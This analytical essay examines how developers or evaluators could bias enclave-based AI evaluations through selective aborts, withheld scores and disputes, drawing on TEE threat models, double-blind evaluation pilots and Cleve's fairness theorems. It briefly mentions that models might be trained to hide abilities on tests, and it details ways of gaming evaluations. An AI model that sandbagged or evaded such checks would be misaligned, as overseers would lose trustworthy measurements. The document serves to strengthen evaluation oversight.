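# Selective aborts, fair release and dispute adjudication in two-party enclave evaluations

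## Why stopping early can corrupt an enclave evaluation

An enclave evaluation tests an AI model while the model's developer and the evaluator keep their secrets from each other. The developer protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which are expensive to produce. The evaluator protects the questions and the grading method. If the developer sees the questions, it can train the model on them, by accident or on purpose, and later scores then mean little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that the developer could also train the model to hide its abilities on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Both sides therefore send their secrets into an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and only the score comes out.

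Enclaves are good at keeping data secret, but they do not guarantee that an evaluation finishes. Whoever runs the machine can switch it off, cut its network connection or withhold the result. If the decision to stop depends on the score, the reported scores are a biased sample, even though each one is genuine.

### From agreed code to a released score

Current server chips can run a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical machine with others) as an enclave, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The chip generates a new encryption key when the enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The host, whoever runs the physical machine and can cut its power or network, sees only ciphertext.

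Attestation lets outsiders verify which program the enclave is running. As the software loads, the system computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each layer. A key rooted in the chip signs the list of fingerprints, and the manufacturer's certificates vouch for the key. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that before sending anything, each party should check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the report contains a random number the party itself supplied, which rules out an old report, and that the fingerprints match the agreed software. The last check works only if anyone can rebuild the software from source and get an identical file. Otherwise, the fingerprints show that some fixed program is running, but not which one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that attestation proves what code someone loaded but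 not that the code is correct, so a program with a backdoor still gets a valid report.

The remaining tool is the commitment, a value that fixes data without revealing it. In the simplest kind, a party joins a file to a long random string and publishes the hash of the result. Nobody can recover the file from the hash, and the party cannot later find a different file that matches the hash. Once the party reveals the file and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

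With commitments added to the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, a generic evaluation goes as follows.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code, on the form of the result (a single percentage, say) and on who receives it.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and the evaluator publishes one to the questions and the pass mark.
3. One of them launches the enclave, usually on rented cloud hardware, and gains one privilege over the other: the power to turn it off.
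4. Both check the attestation.
5. Each sends its secrets over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, where the agreed code compares them with the commitments.
6. Both approve the run, and the enclave puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
7. The enclave encrypts a copy of the score for each recipient, sends the copies out and shuts down.

The commitments prevent either side from swapping the model or the questions once the score is known, but they do not require anyone to reach the last step.

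### What the chip vendors leave out

AMD (2020) distinguishes two senses of availability in its white paper on SEV-SNP. The first is for the host, and AMD guarantees it: the host can regain control or terminate an enclave at any time without the enclave's cooperation. The second would guarantee the enclave something, such as a minimum running time. AMD puts that outside its threat model because a malicious host can always choose never to run the enclave. AMD therefore designed in the host's ability to stop an enclave, for the benefit of cloud companies. AMD still uses the 2020 threat model to decide what to repair. In its security notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declined to fix a reported attack, saying that the attack fell outside that model.

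Intel takes the same position. It writes in its TDX white paper that protecting an enclave against denial of service by the host "is not a security objective", and explains in its specification for Linux guests that this is because the host controls all of the enclave's resources. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report the same exclusion for the current version in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, a review by Google engineers working with Intel. Asad and colleagues class the exclusion as a permanent feature of the architecture that later chips will not change. They advise customers who need availability to rely on redundancy, several clouds and service contracts. This advice is sensible against a careless cloud company, but it does little for an evaluator whose counterparty wants the run to fail.

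The host can do much more than shut an enclave down. Asad and colleagues list pausing, resuming, copying and migrating it at will, and controlling every device presented to it. Those devices include the network card and the disk. Encryption prevents the host from reading or forging the enclave's messages, but the host can still drop them. When two copies of a score leave the machine, a host can let its own copy through and drop the other. AMD's technology protects only data in use. AMD recommends encrypting the disk, but an old encrypted copy still decrypts, so a host can give an enclave out-of-date records. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) treats this as a failure of freshness.

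The host should not know the score before release, but it may be able to guess it. Asad and colleagues note that a host can observe the timing of an enclave's operations even when their content is encrypted. If a model refuses harmful requests in one sentence and complies at length, the running time could plausibly reveal much of a safety score. Breaches are also possible. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw, since fixed, that let a host fully compromise a TDX enclave. A developer who hosts the evaluation has also usually tested the same model already, and may be able to predict the score from those results.

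### Refusing, crashing, withholding, disputing

If a party refuses before the evaluation starts, no score exists, and everyone can see that no evaluation took place. The refusal may still be informative, since a developer who has tested privately can decline exactly when it expects to fail. The remedy for this has to come from rules about who must submit to testing.

A host can crash the evaluation after it starts but before anyone has seen the result. To the other side, a deliberate crash looks like a power cut or a driver bug, and most crashes are presumably innocent. A crash unrelated to the outcome wastes money but doesn't bias the evaluation. A selective abort is one that depends on the result, whether the party has seen the result or only predicted it. For example, the host might crash the evaluation because the running time looks bad.

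Withholding is worse because the party who stops the process already knows the score and no longer has to guess it, while the other side doesn't have it. This can happen when the host drops the evaluator's copy, or when the parties agreed that only the developer would receive the result and the developer doesn't share it.

In a dispute, both sides have the score but one rejects it, claiming, for example, that the enclave tested the wrong version of the model, the grader was faulty, or someone tampered with the machine. Nobody stopped the evaluation early, so a better way of releasing results does not help. The parties need evidence that a neutral adjudicator can judge without seeing the weights or the questions.

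### Fairness and the ideal trusted party

Cryptographers make these distinctions exact by imagining a trusted party whom nobody can corrupt. In the standard version, which Moran, Naor and Segev describe in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, both sides send their inputs to the trusted party, who computes the result and gives each side its output. For an evaluation, the trusted party would take the weights and the questions, run the test and tell both sides the score. Fairness means that either both sides learn the score or neither does. A real protocol, which has no trusted party, is secure if a cheater can do no more harm in it than in the imagined setting.

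A theorem Richard Cleve published in 1986 shows that two parties cannot meet that standard in general, so the usual definition weakens the ideal. Under security with abort, the trusted party gives the cheater its output first. If the cheater then answers "continue", the honest side receives its output too. If the cheater answers "abort", the honest side receives only ⊥, meaning no output. The cheater cannot change the score or learn anything about the other side's secrets beyond the score. Its only choice is whether the honest side receives its output, but it makes that choice after seeing the result.

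*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) places fairness between this guarantee and a stronger one, full security. Under full security, a cheater cannot keep the honest parties from getting their output. Under fairness, it can abort, but only before it has learned anything from the computation. Fairness therefore rules out withholding but permits a blind crash, while full security rules out both. None of the three definitions covers disputes, and they barely cover refusal. The trusted party of Moran and colleagues replaces an invalid input with a default one, which makes sense for a coin toss, but a missing AI model has no sensible default.

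In *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (2024), "selective abort" means that a cheater sees its own output and then chooses which honest parties get no output. A two-party evaluation has only one honest party to cut off, so the important question is whether the decision to stop depends on the score.

Running a computation on trusted hardware does not by itself guarantee more than security with abort. In the protocol of *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a corrupt host can refuse to submit messages, delay them or send malformed ones. Each causes an abort, which the security definition allows because it guarantees neither fairness nor availability.

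### The arithmetic of discarded runs

One yes-or-no decision per run sounds like a small power. Suppose a model passes a safety test 30% of the time, with the variation coming from freshly drawn questions or from randomness in the model's answers. The developer hosts, sees each score first, and reports every failure as a crash. If the runs are independent, the chance that five of them include at least one pass is

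1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 0.83.

Nine runs bring it to 96%. Even a model that passes only 5% of the time gets through 23% of the time with five attempts. (If the questions are fixed and the model is deterministic, every run gives the same score and repetition gains nothing.)

Hiding failed runs makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is good. Suppose a good model passes 95% of the time and the weak one 30%. In a single honest run, the good model is about 3.2 times as likely to pass. With up to five attempts and the failures hidden, the good model almost always shows a pass and the weak one does so 83% of the time, so the ratio drops to 1.2. The pass then provides almost no information about which model is better, even though the enclave computed it correctly and the attestation is valid. A reliable count of the runs that began would restore much of that information, since the weak model needs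 more than one attempt 70% of the time and the good one only 5%.

The host can bias the results without seeing the score. If it guesses outcomes correctly 80% of the time and crashes every run it expects to fail, the pass rate among completed runs rises from 30% to 63%. An evaluator who hosts and wants to show that a model is dangerous can instead crash the runs it expects to pass.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

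No public case shows a party crashing an enclave to hide a score. The closest documented parallel is from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models using visitors' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could privately test several unreleased variants there and publish a score only for the one they released. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They counted none from academic laboratories.

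Their statistical argument extends the five-run example to continuous scores. If a provider measures N equally good variants and keeps the highest score, the expected value of that score is higher than that of a single measurement whenever N is at least 2 and the measurements vary. To test this on the real leaderboard, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

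The operators, then trading as LMArena, disputed most of this. They wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere, the company behind the study, had itself tested nine. They also objected to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because they considered its variance arbitrary. The objection has merit, and the paper's own figures are inconsistent, with one passage giving about 100 points from 10 variants and another about 50 from 20. LMArena also answered that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap and that the gap between them is ordinary noise.

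The gap between the two identical submissions' scores is probably noise, but a provider that keeps the higher score benefits from noise. The intervals are about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the better of two identical submissions would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 a little over 20 points too high. LMArena estimates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes on the released model arrive. That correction works for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but an enclave evaluation on a secret question set may well produce a single score, with no later data to correct the bias.

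How Meta chose among its 27 variants is not public. Trask and colleagues cite the case as a laboratory "publishing the top scorer", but the evidence does not establish this because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores. Meta later acknowledged entering a Llama 4 version optimized for the leaderboard, and The Decoder reported that the ordinary version scored significantly worse. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks. These admissions concern swapped models, which a commitment to the weights would expose, but commitments do not address the separate problem of discarded scores.

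Singh and colleagues asked the operators to ban retraction and permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has partly complied. Under the rules of 30 April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, nobody can pause or terminate the test of a public model once it starts, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. If a provider tested the model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A provider can still withdraw an unreleased model during a test, and Arena shares the results of completed private tests only with the provider.

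## The double-blind evaluation pilots of 2024 to 2026

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran a small enclave evaluation with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on a machine with AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support enclave protection.

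Each organisation kept its assets on its own server and showed the other a mock version, with invented contents in the same format. A researcher from either side could write test code against the mocks and submit it, along with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and could check the project's recorded actions in a shared log. After the final approval, the enclave received the assets over an encrypted channel and ran the code. It sent the result only to the researcher who had started the run, and then shut down.

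The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues gave no score, and a score on five questions would have meant little. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would probably not allow for an unreleased model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed its central goal, because neither organisation had entrusted real secrets to the enclave.

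### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The first evaluations with real secrets came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

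AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry group MLCommons runs. These prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute wrote its own private prompts to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context. For the AVERI run, the enclave was a Google Cloud machine with Intel's TDX and a single H100. PySyft, OpenMined's software for submitting and approving code across organisations, coordinated the work.

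According to the 2026 technical report by Trask and colleagues, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined adds that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. In the report's general scheme, by contrast, the enclave grades the outputs and releases only aggregate figures. Because AVERI's staff graded the answers after they left the enclave, attestation can help show which software produced the answers but provides no evidence about the grades.

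The pilot showed that the procedure works for a real proprietary model and a real secret benchmark, but neither the technical report nor Google's announcement gives a score. Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, as in 2024, and that computing overhead matters less. They take their figure for the enclave's overhead, under 5%, from a 2023 NVIDIA article and report no measurement of their own.

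Cooperating parties ran all of these pilots, and staff of Google, AVERI, MLCommons, OpenMined and the Singapore institute wrote the technical report together. As far as outsiders can tell, no party had a reason to crash a run or suppress a result, so the pilots do not test how a party behaves when the result is unwelcome. The protocol gives some indication of what such a party could do.

### Stopping at each of the seven steps

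Trask and colleagues describe seven steps but do not discuss what happens if somebody stops partway. The answers below are inferences from their description.

| Step | Who could stop | What they would know | What trace would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sides gather their assets and agree to collaborate | Either side | Whatever their own earlier tests showed | Correspondence, perhaps a contract |
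| 2. One side launches the enclave and pays for it | Either side; from now on the launcher and the cloud company can also switch the enclave off | Nothing new | Billing and usage records, held by the launcher and the cloud company |
| 3. Both sides request an attestation | Either side, with good reason if the software is wrong | Which software is running | A signed report that each side can keep |
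| 4. The sides exchange mock assets (optional) | Either side | The format of the other side's assets, or more if a mock is too faithful | The mock files |
| 5. Both sides upload code and secrets | Either side | The host may see roughly how much data arrived | Encrypted traffic, but no commitment to the model or the questions |
| 6. Both sides review the redacted code and approve the run | Either side, by not approving | Parts of the other side's code, possibly including how it computes the score | The approvals that each side sent |
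| 7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result | The launcher or the cloud company during the run; a sole recipient can withhold the result afterwards | Timing during the run, and the result itself after release | Two approvals, which do not show whether the run finished |

Before step 7 there is no result to hide, and stopping amounts to a refusal that both sides can see. But the developer may be able to estimate its result even before step 1, because MLCommons provides practice prompts for AILuminate alongside the hidden ones. The code review in step 6 then gives a developer who expects a bad score the most respectable way to avoid the evaluation. Review was slow even among partners who wanted the pilot to succeed, and such a developer could keep finding problems in the evaluator's code for months.

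A crash during step 7 is harder to interpret. It destroys the enclave's keys, so the prompts stay secret and the evaluator has little reason to refuse another attempt. But the seven steps don't require the developer to bring back the same model. Without a commitment to the weights, the developer could upload a more cautious version the second time, and the evaluator would not be able to tell.

Trask and colleagues do not say which party launched the enclave in the 2026 pilot and so could turn it off. Even if AVERI held the account, it depended on Google, the developer's parent company, to keep the machine on, because the machine was in Google's cloud. The 2024 pilot had a better arrangement, since Microsoft ran the hardware and was neither the developer nor the evaluator. But a neutral cloud company does not help if the developer holds the account, so the launcher would have to be neutral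 as well.

When the parties submit their code, they also choose whether one or both of them will receive the result. If only the developer receives it, the developer can hide a failure without shutting down the machine, and the evaluator has only evidence that it approved a run. If only the evaluator receives it, a developer who controls the machine has to guess the result when deciding whether to crash the run. The AVERI run worked this way, and it seems the better choice when the main worry is a developer hiding a failure. But it also lets the evaluator hide a success. AVERI alone held the answers and the grades, so Google could not have proved that AVERI was withholding a good score.

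Sending the result to both sides looks fairest, but a single enclave cannot guarantee that both copies get past the host.

### What the pilot's limits would mean in a dispute

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the set-up. These would all have mattered to an adjudicator if AVERI had published a bad score and Google had rejected it, or if AVERI had accused Google of leaking the prompts.

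One concerns the code that runs the model, which developers often want to keep secret. Such code consists largely of calls to open-source libraries like PyTorch, so the intended solution lets the developer black out the parts it wants to hide, provided that those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict checks this. Gemini did not fit the scheme, and rebuilding it from open-source layers alone was too large a job for the project. As a result, some of the code was neither inspected nor restricted to the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

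Attestation can show that an agreed package ran, but an adjudicator would have to read the hidden code to find out whether it leaked prompts or altered answers. Google would have to trust the adjudicator with the code, and AVERI would have to trust the adjudicator to judge it. Uninspected code could also carry out a selective abort from inside the enclave. It handles unencrypted prompts and answers, so it could be written to fail after a certain number of harmful answers, and the host would not need to guess anything from timing. There is no sign that Gemini's code did this, but a valid attestation would not rule it out.

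Inspecting the main program may not be enough either. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an enclave system that loaded configuration files after the attestation had recorded its fingerprints. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used one of these files to make the system load hostile code, and users checking the fingerprints would not have noticed. The flaw, since fixed, was one of 28 issues in the audit. An adjudicator would therefore need to know everything the program read at startup, including settings that look harmless.

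Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build uses private signing keys as an input. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated the build process. An adjudicator can confirm that the fingerprint matches the one Google published, but has to trust Google and the outside validator that it corresponds to the public source code.

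Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In principle, Google alone could sign a false report, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to cheat. This may be tolerable while the parties are on good terms, but in a dispute Google would be supplying evidence in its own case. The 2024 pilot used verification services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which had no direct stake in the result. For a contested evaluation, each side should probably keep a report signed by the chip maker and check it with software of its own choosing.

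A disagreement about the grades would fall outside the enclave. The adjudicator would need the answers, proof that the enclave produced them, and the grading rules that applied. It could be unclear which rules those were, since Trask and colleagues give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and attribute the hazard definitions and violation criteria to version 1.4 in another. There may be a simple explanation, but committing to the grading rules before the run would remove the doubt. If the enclave also signed a hash of the answers, AVERI could show the full transcript to the adjudicator alone and prove that it had changed nothing.

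### Attestable Audits and the clean room

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that leaves a better record. When the enclave starts, it creates a fresh key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation and use the key to send in the model, the test code and the data. The enclave runs the test, produces a single aggregate score and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of all three inputs. It publishes the statement in a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect deletions and alterations. When the developer later offers the model to the public from another enclave, users can verify that it is the model that received the score.

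This would resolve many disputes about whether the enclave tested the right version, since an adjudicator could compare hashes without seeing the weights. It works less well when the model is too big for the enclave. The developer can then have an enclave compress the model, by storing its weights less precisely, and attest that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the small version as a valid approximation. A developer with a bad score might disagree with some justification, because in their prototype a compressed Llama 3.1 model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in.

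Their threat model excludes denial of service, so a host can still end the run. It may also be able to withhold the score. Unless the enclave sends its final statement to the log over an encrypted connection, the host can read the statement on its way out and block it. The attestation at the start is more useful here than the paper suggests. If it goes into the same log, a start with no matching result shows that a run began and did not finish, and anyone can count such cases. The evaluator could insist on seeing the entry before uploading anything. But the entry contains only the enclave's software fingerprints and its public key, so the parties would have to add their names and commitments to the entry to show whose run was unfinished and which model it involved.

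The prototype also shows how much a developer could gain from repeated attempts. Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed model on 500 MMLU questions in each of three hardware configurations, one with the enclave and two without, and it scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attributed the differences to randomness in the model's word sampling. With a pass mark of 50%, the same model would have passed twice and failed once.

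Repeated attempts were expensive on this prototype, which used Amazon's Nitro enclaves and no GPU. According to the paper's price list, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) against $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference matches the price of running on ordinary processors without an enclave. Enclaves that include GPUs have since made evaluations far cheaper, but they also make it cheaper to discard a run and try again.

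*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for the enclave hosting company Tinfoil, describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran a much larger model, GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spanning eight H200 GPUs, and measured an overhead of 33% to 38%. Most of the overhead came from the tool for looking inside the model, which forces the processor to send the GPU its instructions one at a time across an encrypted link. Ordinary use of a model in such an enclave has an overhead of about 5% to 7%.

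The design, called a verifiable clean room, lets the evaluator see the model's answers and, within limits, record and steer its internal activity. Such data might reveal much about the weights, so the clean room restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. This creates another point at which an evaluation can be stopped. If the developer operates the export check, it may see a result before the evaluator does, and it can block an unwelcome one by claiming that it reveals too much about the model. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on the export rules in advance, running them as attested code inside the enclave, and recording every refusal where both sides can see it.

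## Cleve's coin-toss theorem and partially fair protocols

If a host can deliver only its own copy of the score, an obvious remedy is to release the score in many small steps, so that neither side ever knows much more of it than the other. Cryptographers worked out the limits of this approach by studying a simpler task, a coin toss between two parties who do not trust each other.

The usual coin-tossing method comes from Manuel Blum. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob announces a random bit, and Alice opens her commitment. The coin is heads if the bits differ and tails if they match. Alice learns the outcome first, so she can refuse to open the commitment when she dislikes the outcome. Bob then knows that she cheated, but he has no result. If he tosses a coin by himself instead, Alice gets the outcome she wants 75% of the time, because she gets it half the time straight away and half of the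 remaining time from Bob's toss.

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that extra rounds can reduce this advantage but never remove it. Suppose a protocol has r rounds, Alice and then Bob sends one message in each, and honest parties always end with the same coin. Then either Alice or Bob can push the other's coin at least 1/(8r + 2) away from 50% just by following the instructions and quitting at a well-chosen moment.

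### The proof

An honest party must output a coin even if the other quits, so each always has a default output ready. Let aᵢ be the coin Alice would output if Bob quit just before sending his round-i message. Let bᵢ be the coin Bob would output if Alice quit just after sending her round-i message. If nobody quits, Alice outputs aᵣ₊₁ and Bob outputs bᵣ.

Before any message passes, Alice can already compute a₁ and Bob can compute b₀. These two coins are independent, so if both are fair they agree half the time. At the end, aᵣ₊₁ and bᵣ always agree. Each message updates one default, which gives a chain of pairs:

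(a₁, b₀) → (a₁, b₁) → (a₂, b₁) → (a₂, b₂) → … → (aᵣ₊₁, bᵣ)

The probability that the two parties agree must rise from 1/2 to 1 over 2r messages. Cleve showed that every step in this increase gives a party an opportunity to cheat.

Take the step from (aᵢ, bᵢ₋₁) to (aᵢ, bᵢ), which Alice's round-i message causes, and suppose Alice wants Bob to output heads. She plays honestly up to round i and computes aᵢ before sending anything. If aᵢ is heads, she sends her message and then quits, so Bob outputs bᵢ. If aᵢ is tails, she quits at once and Bob outputs bᵢ₋₁. A mirror-image strategy aims for tails. Add up how far each of the two strategies pushes Bob's coin towards its target, and the sum is

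Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] + Pr[aᵢ ≠ bᵢ₋₁] − 1 = Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁],

which is exactly the gain in agreement at that step. Bob has the same two strategies for each of his own messages. That makes 4r strategies, and when their biases are added the intermediate terms cancel, leaving 1 − Pr[a₁ = b₀].

One more strategy covers protocols whose starting defaults are biased. Alice quits before sending anything, and Bob outputs b₀. Since a₁ and b₀ are independent, they agree with probability at most that of the likelier value of b₀, so this strategy biases Bob's coin by at least Pr[a₁ = b₀] − 1/2. The 4r + 1 biases therefore add up to at least 1/2, so the largest is at least 1/(8r + 2). If honest parties agree only with probability 1/2 + ε, the same argument gives a bias of at least ε/(4r + 1).

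Better encryption cannot prevent this cheating, because the cheater does not need to break any encryption. It runs the honest program, looks one step ahead and decides whether to stop. A host that can cut a network connection has all the power that the proof requires of a cheater. The proof assumes that the parties can rely only on each other's messages, so two enclaves with trustworthy clocks can avoid the limit it establishes.

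### From coins to other functions

Cleve's theorem implies that no fair protocol exists for exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when two input bits differ. Two parties could use such a protocol to toss a coin, which the theorem rules out. Each would submit a random bit, and the output would be a fair coin toss as long as one of them was honest. A cheater who refused to submit a bit would gain nothing, since the trusted party would fill in a default and the other bit would still be random. *A full characterization of functions that imply fair coin tossing* extends this reasoning to every function that two parties could use to toss a fair coin.

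Cleve also extended the theorem to larger groups in which half the members may cheat. Moran and colleagues note that efficient and completely fair protocols exist when a majority is honest, given a channel on which everyone hears the same messages. Adding a neutral third party can therefore make complete fairness possible, provided that it does not collude with either of the other two.

### What a hundred rounds can achieve

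For r = 100, Cleve's floor is 1/802, or about 0.12 percentage points, so some cheater can make the coin land on the side it wants at least 50.12% of the time. A bias this small would hardly matter in an AI evaluation, but cryptographers normally want failure probabilities too small to notice. Lowering the floor to one in a trillion would take more than 100 billion rounds.

For two decades, the best known protocol had a much larger bias than the lower bound. The parties toss r coins by a method like Blum's and take the majority. If one party refuses to reveal a coin, the other replaces that coin and all later ones with its own random bits. Cleve showed that the bias is of order 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. At 100 rounds, the bias is ten percentage points times an unstated constant. With 101 coins, the first 100 split evenly about 8% of the time, and the last coin then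 decides the result. A cheater who withholds that coin only when it is unfavourable gains about 2 percentage points, and better timing could gain more.

There was some reason to think that 1/√r was the best possible bias. Moran and colleagues cite a later result by Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo, which implies that no protocol can do better if its security rests only on commitments used as a sealed component. Moran and colleagues avoided this limit by using a stronger tool, oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of a sender's two messages without the sender learning which. Their protocol has a bias of at most 1/(4r − c) for a constant c, or about 0.25 percentage points at 100 rounds. This brought the best protocol's bias to within a factor of two of the minimum set by Cleve's theorem.

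In each round of the protocol, both parties receive a bit. Before a secret round, the bits are independent and random, and from that round on, both parties receive the same final coin. A cheater gains only by quitting in the secret round, which happens with probability at most 1/r. Even then, the other party is left with a random bit that matches the final coin half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). The bound is tight, since a party that wants heads can achieve almost exactly that bias by quitting the first time it sees tails.

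The last factor of two comes from alternating who learns first. A party that always learns second cannot cheat, so Moran and colleagues let Alice learn first in odd rounds and Bob in even ones. Each can then exploit only half of the possible secret rounds. Tossing a coin at the start to decide who learns first would not work as well, because an attacker could wait for the outcome before choosing which party to corrupt.

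### Decoys and the secret round

*Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2010) extended the method from coin tosses to functions of secret inputs. Its standard, 1/p-security, compares the protocol with an ideal world in which a trusted party always gives both sides the result. No efficient test may distinguish the two with an advantage greater than 1/p plus a negligible amount. With p = 100, the combined risk of everything that can go wrong, including one side getting the result alone, is at most about 1%.

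1. A dealer takes both inputs, computes the true result and picks a secret round at random from 1 to r.
2. The dealer writes a list of r values for each party. From the secret round onwards, every value is the true result. Each earlier value is a decoy, which the dealer gets by combining the party's own input with a random substitute for the other side's input. A decoy therefore contains no information about the other side's secret.
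3. The dealer splits every value into two shares. Each share alone is random noise, and together they give the value. Each party receives one share of everything, with tags that expose any alteration.
4. In every round, the second party sends the share that the first party needs, and the first party then returns the favour.
5. If one party stops, the other takes the last value it reconstructed as its output.

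The parties can produce the shares without a real dealer by running an ordinary protocol that is secure with abort. That security is enough because a cheater who quits at that stage has only random-looking values.

Fairness fails only if the first party stops exactly in the secret round. If it stops earlier, neither side has the result, and if it stops later, both do. The second party can never get the result alone, because the first party always gets it first.

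The danger is that the first party recognises the true result when it appears. Suppose the party already knows what the result will be, and quits the first time that value comes up. If each decoy shows the same value with probability α, the chance of hitting the secret round is

(1/r) × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] < 1/(αr),

because the secret round is equally likely to be any of the r rounds and no earlier decoy may have triggered the exit. Gordon and Katz prove that no strategy can beat 1/(αr).

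If the second party has only a few possible inputs, a random substitute often matches the real one. With |Y| possible inputs, α is at least 1/|Y|, so p × |Y| rounds are enough. This version keeps the inputs private. A small change also makes it secure with abort, which is to send the second party a blank instead of a decoy in the round just before the secret one. If the first party then gets the result alone, the second has no output rather than a false one.

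This calculation fails for very large inputs, because a random substitute may almost never produce the true result. Gordon and Katz therefore draw a decoy uniformly from the possible outputs with probability 1/p. With |Z| possible outputs, α is then at least 1/(p|Z|), and the protocol needs p² × |Z| rounds. For a pass/fail verdict and p = 100, that is 20,000 rounds, or about 17 minutes at a twentieth of a second per round. A whole-number percentage, with 101 possible values, would need about a million rounds, or 14 hours.

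This version still keeps the inputs private, but it gives up security with abort. If the second party quits early, the first may get a verdict that no choice of input could have produced. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Gordon and Katz show that no protocol for checking whether two long secret strings are equal can be both secure with abort and 1/p-secure for any p noticeably above 4. They also give a function, whose inputs and outputs are all huge, that no protocol can compute with 1/p-security even for p slightly above 2. Their method would therefore work for an evaluation that releases a verdict, but not in general for one that releases whole transcripts.

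### Using an enclave as the dealer

In an evaluation, an enclave could take the dealer's place. It would run the test, give each side its shares and shut down. The host could still drop the evaluator's shares, but the host's own shares would then be useless, which would remove most of the benefit of letting one copy through and blocking the other.

Implementing the construction literally would be impractical here, because the decoys would require running the model on thousands of random question sets and the questions on thousands of random models. Simpler decoys would take less computation. Until the secret round, the enclave could give the developer coin flips marked "pass" or "fail" and give the evaluator blanks. Then α is 1/2, and 200 rounds keep the chance that only the developer gets the verdict at or below 1%. A developer who quits at the first "fail" would abandon nearly every run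 within a few rounds, whether the model is good or bad, so its aborts would reveal and hide almost nothing about the verdict.

Gordon and Katz do not analyse this variant, and it treats the two sides unequally. If the evaluator quits as soon as a real verdict arrives, the developer holds the same verdict but cannot tell whether it is real or a coin flip. Giving both sides coin flips would be worse, because a developer whose model is bound to fail could quit in the first round and leave the evaluator with a "pass" half the time. Gordon and Katz find the same flaw in older protocols that mask the answer with gradually decreasing noise.

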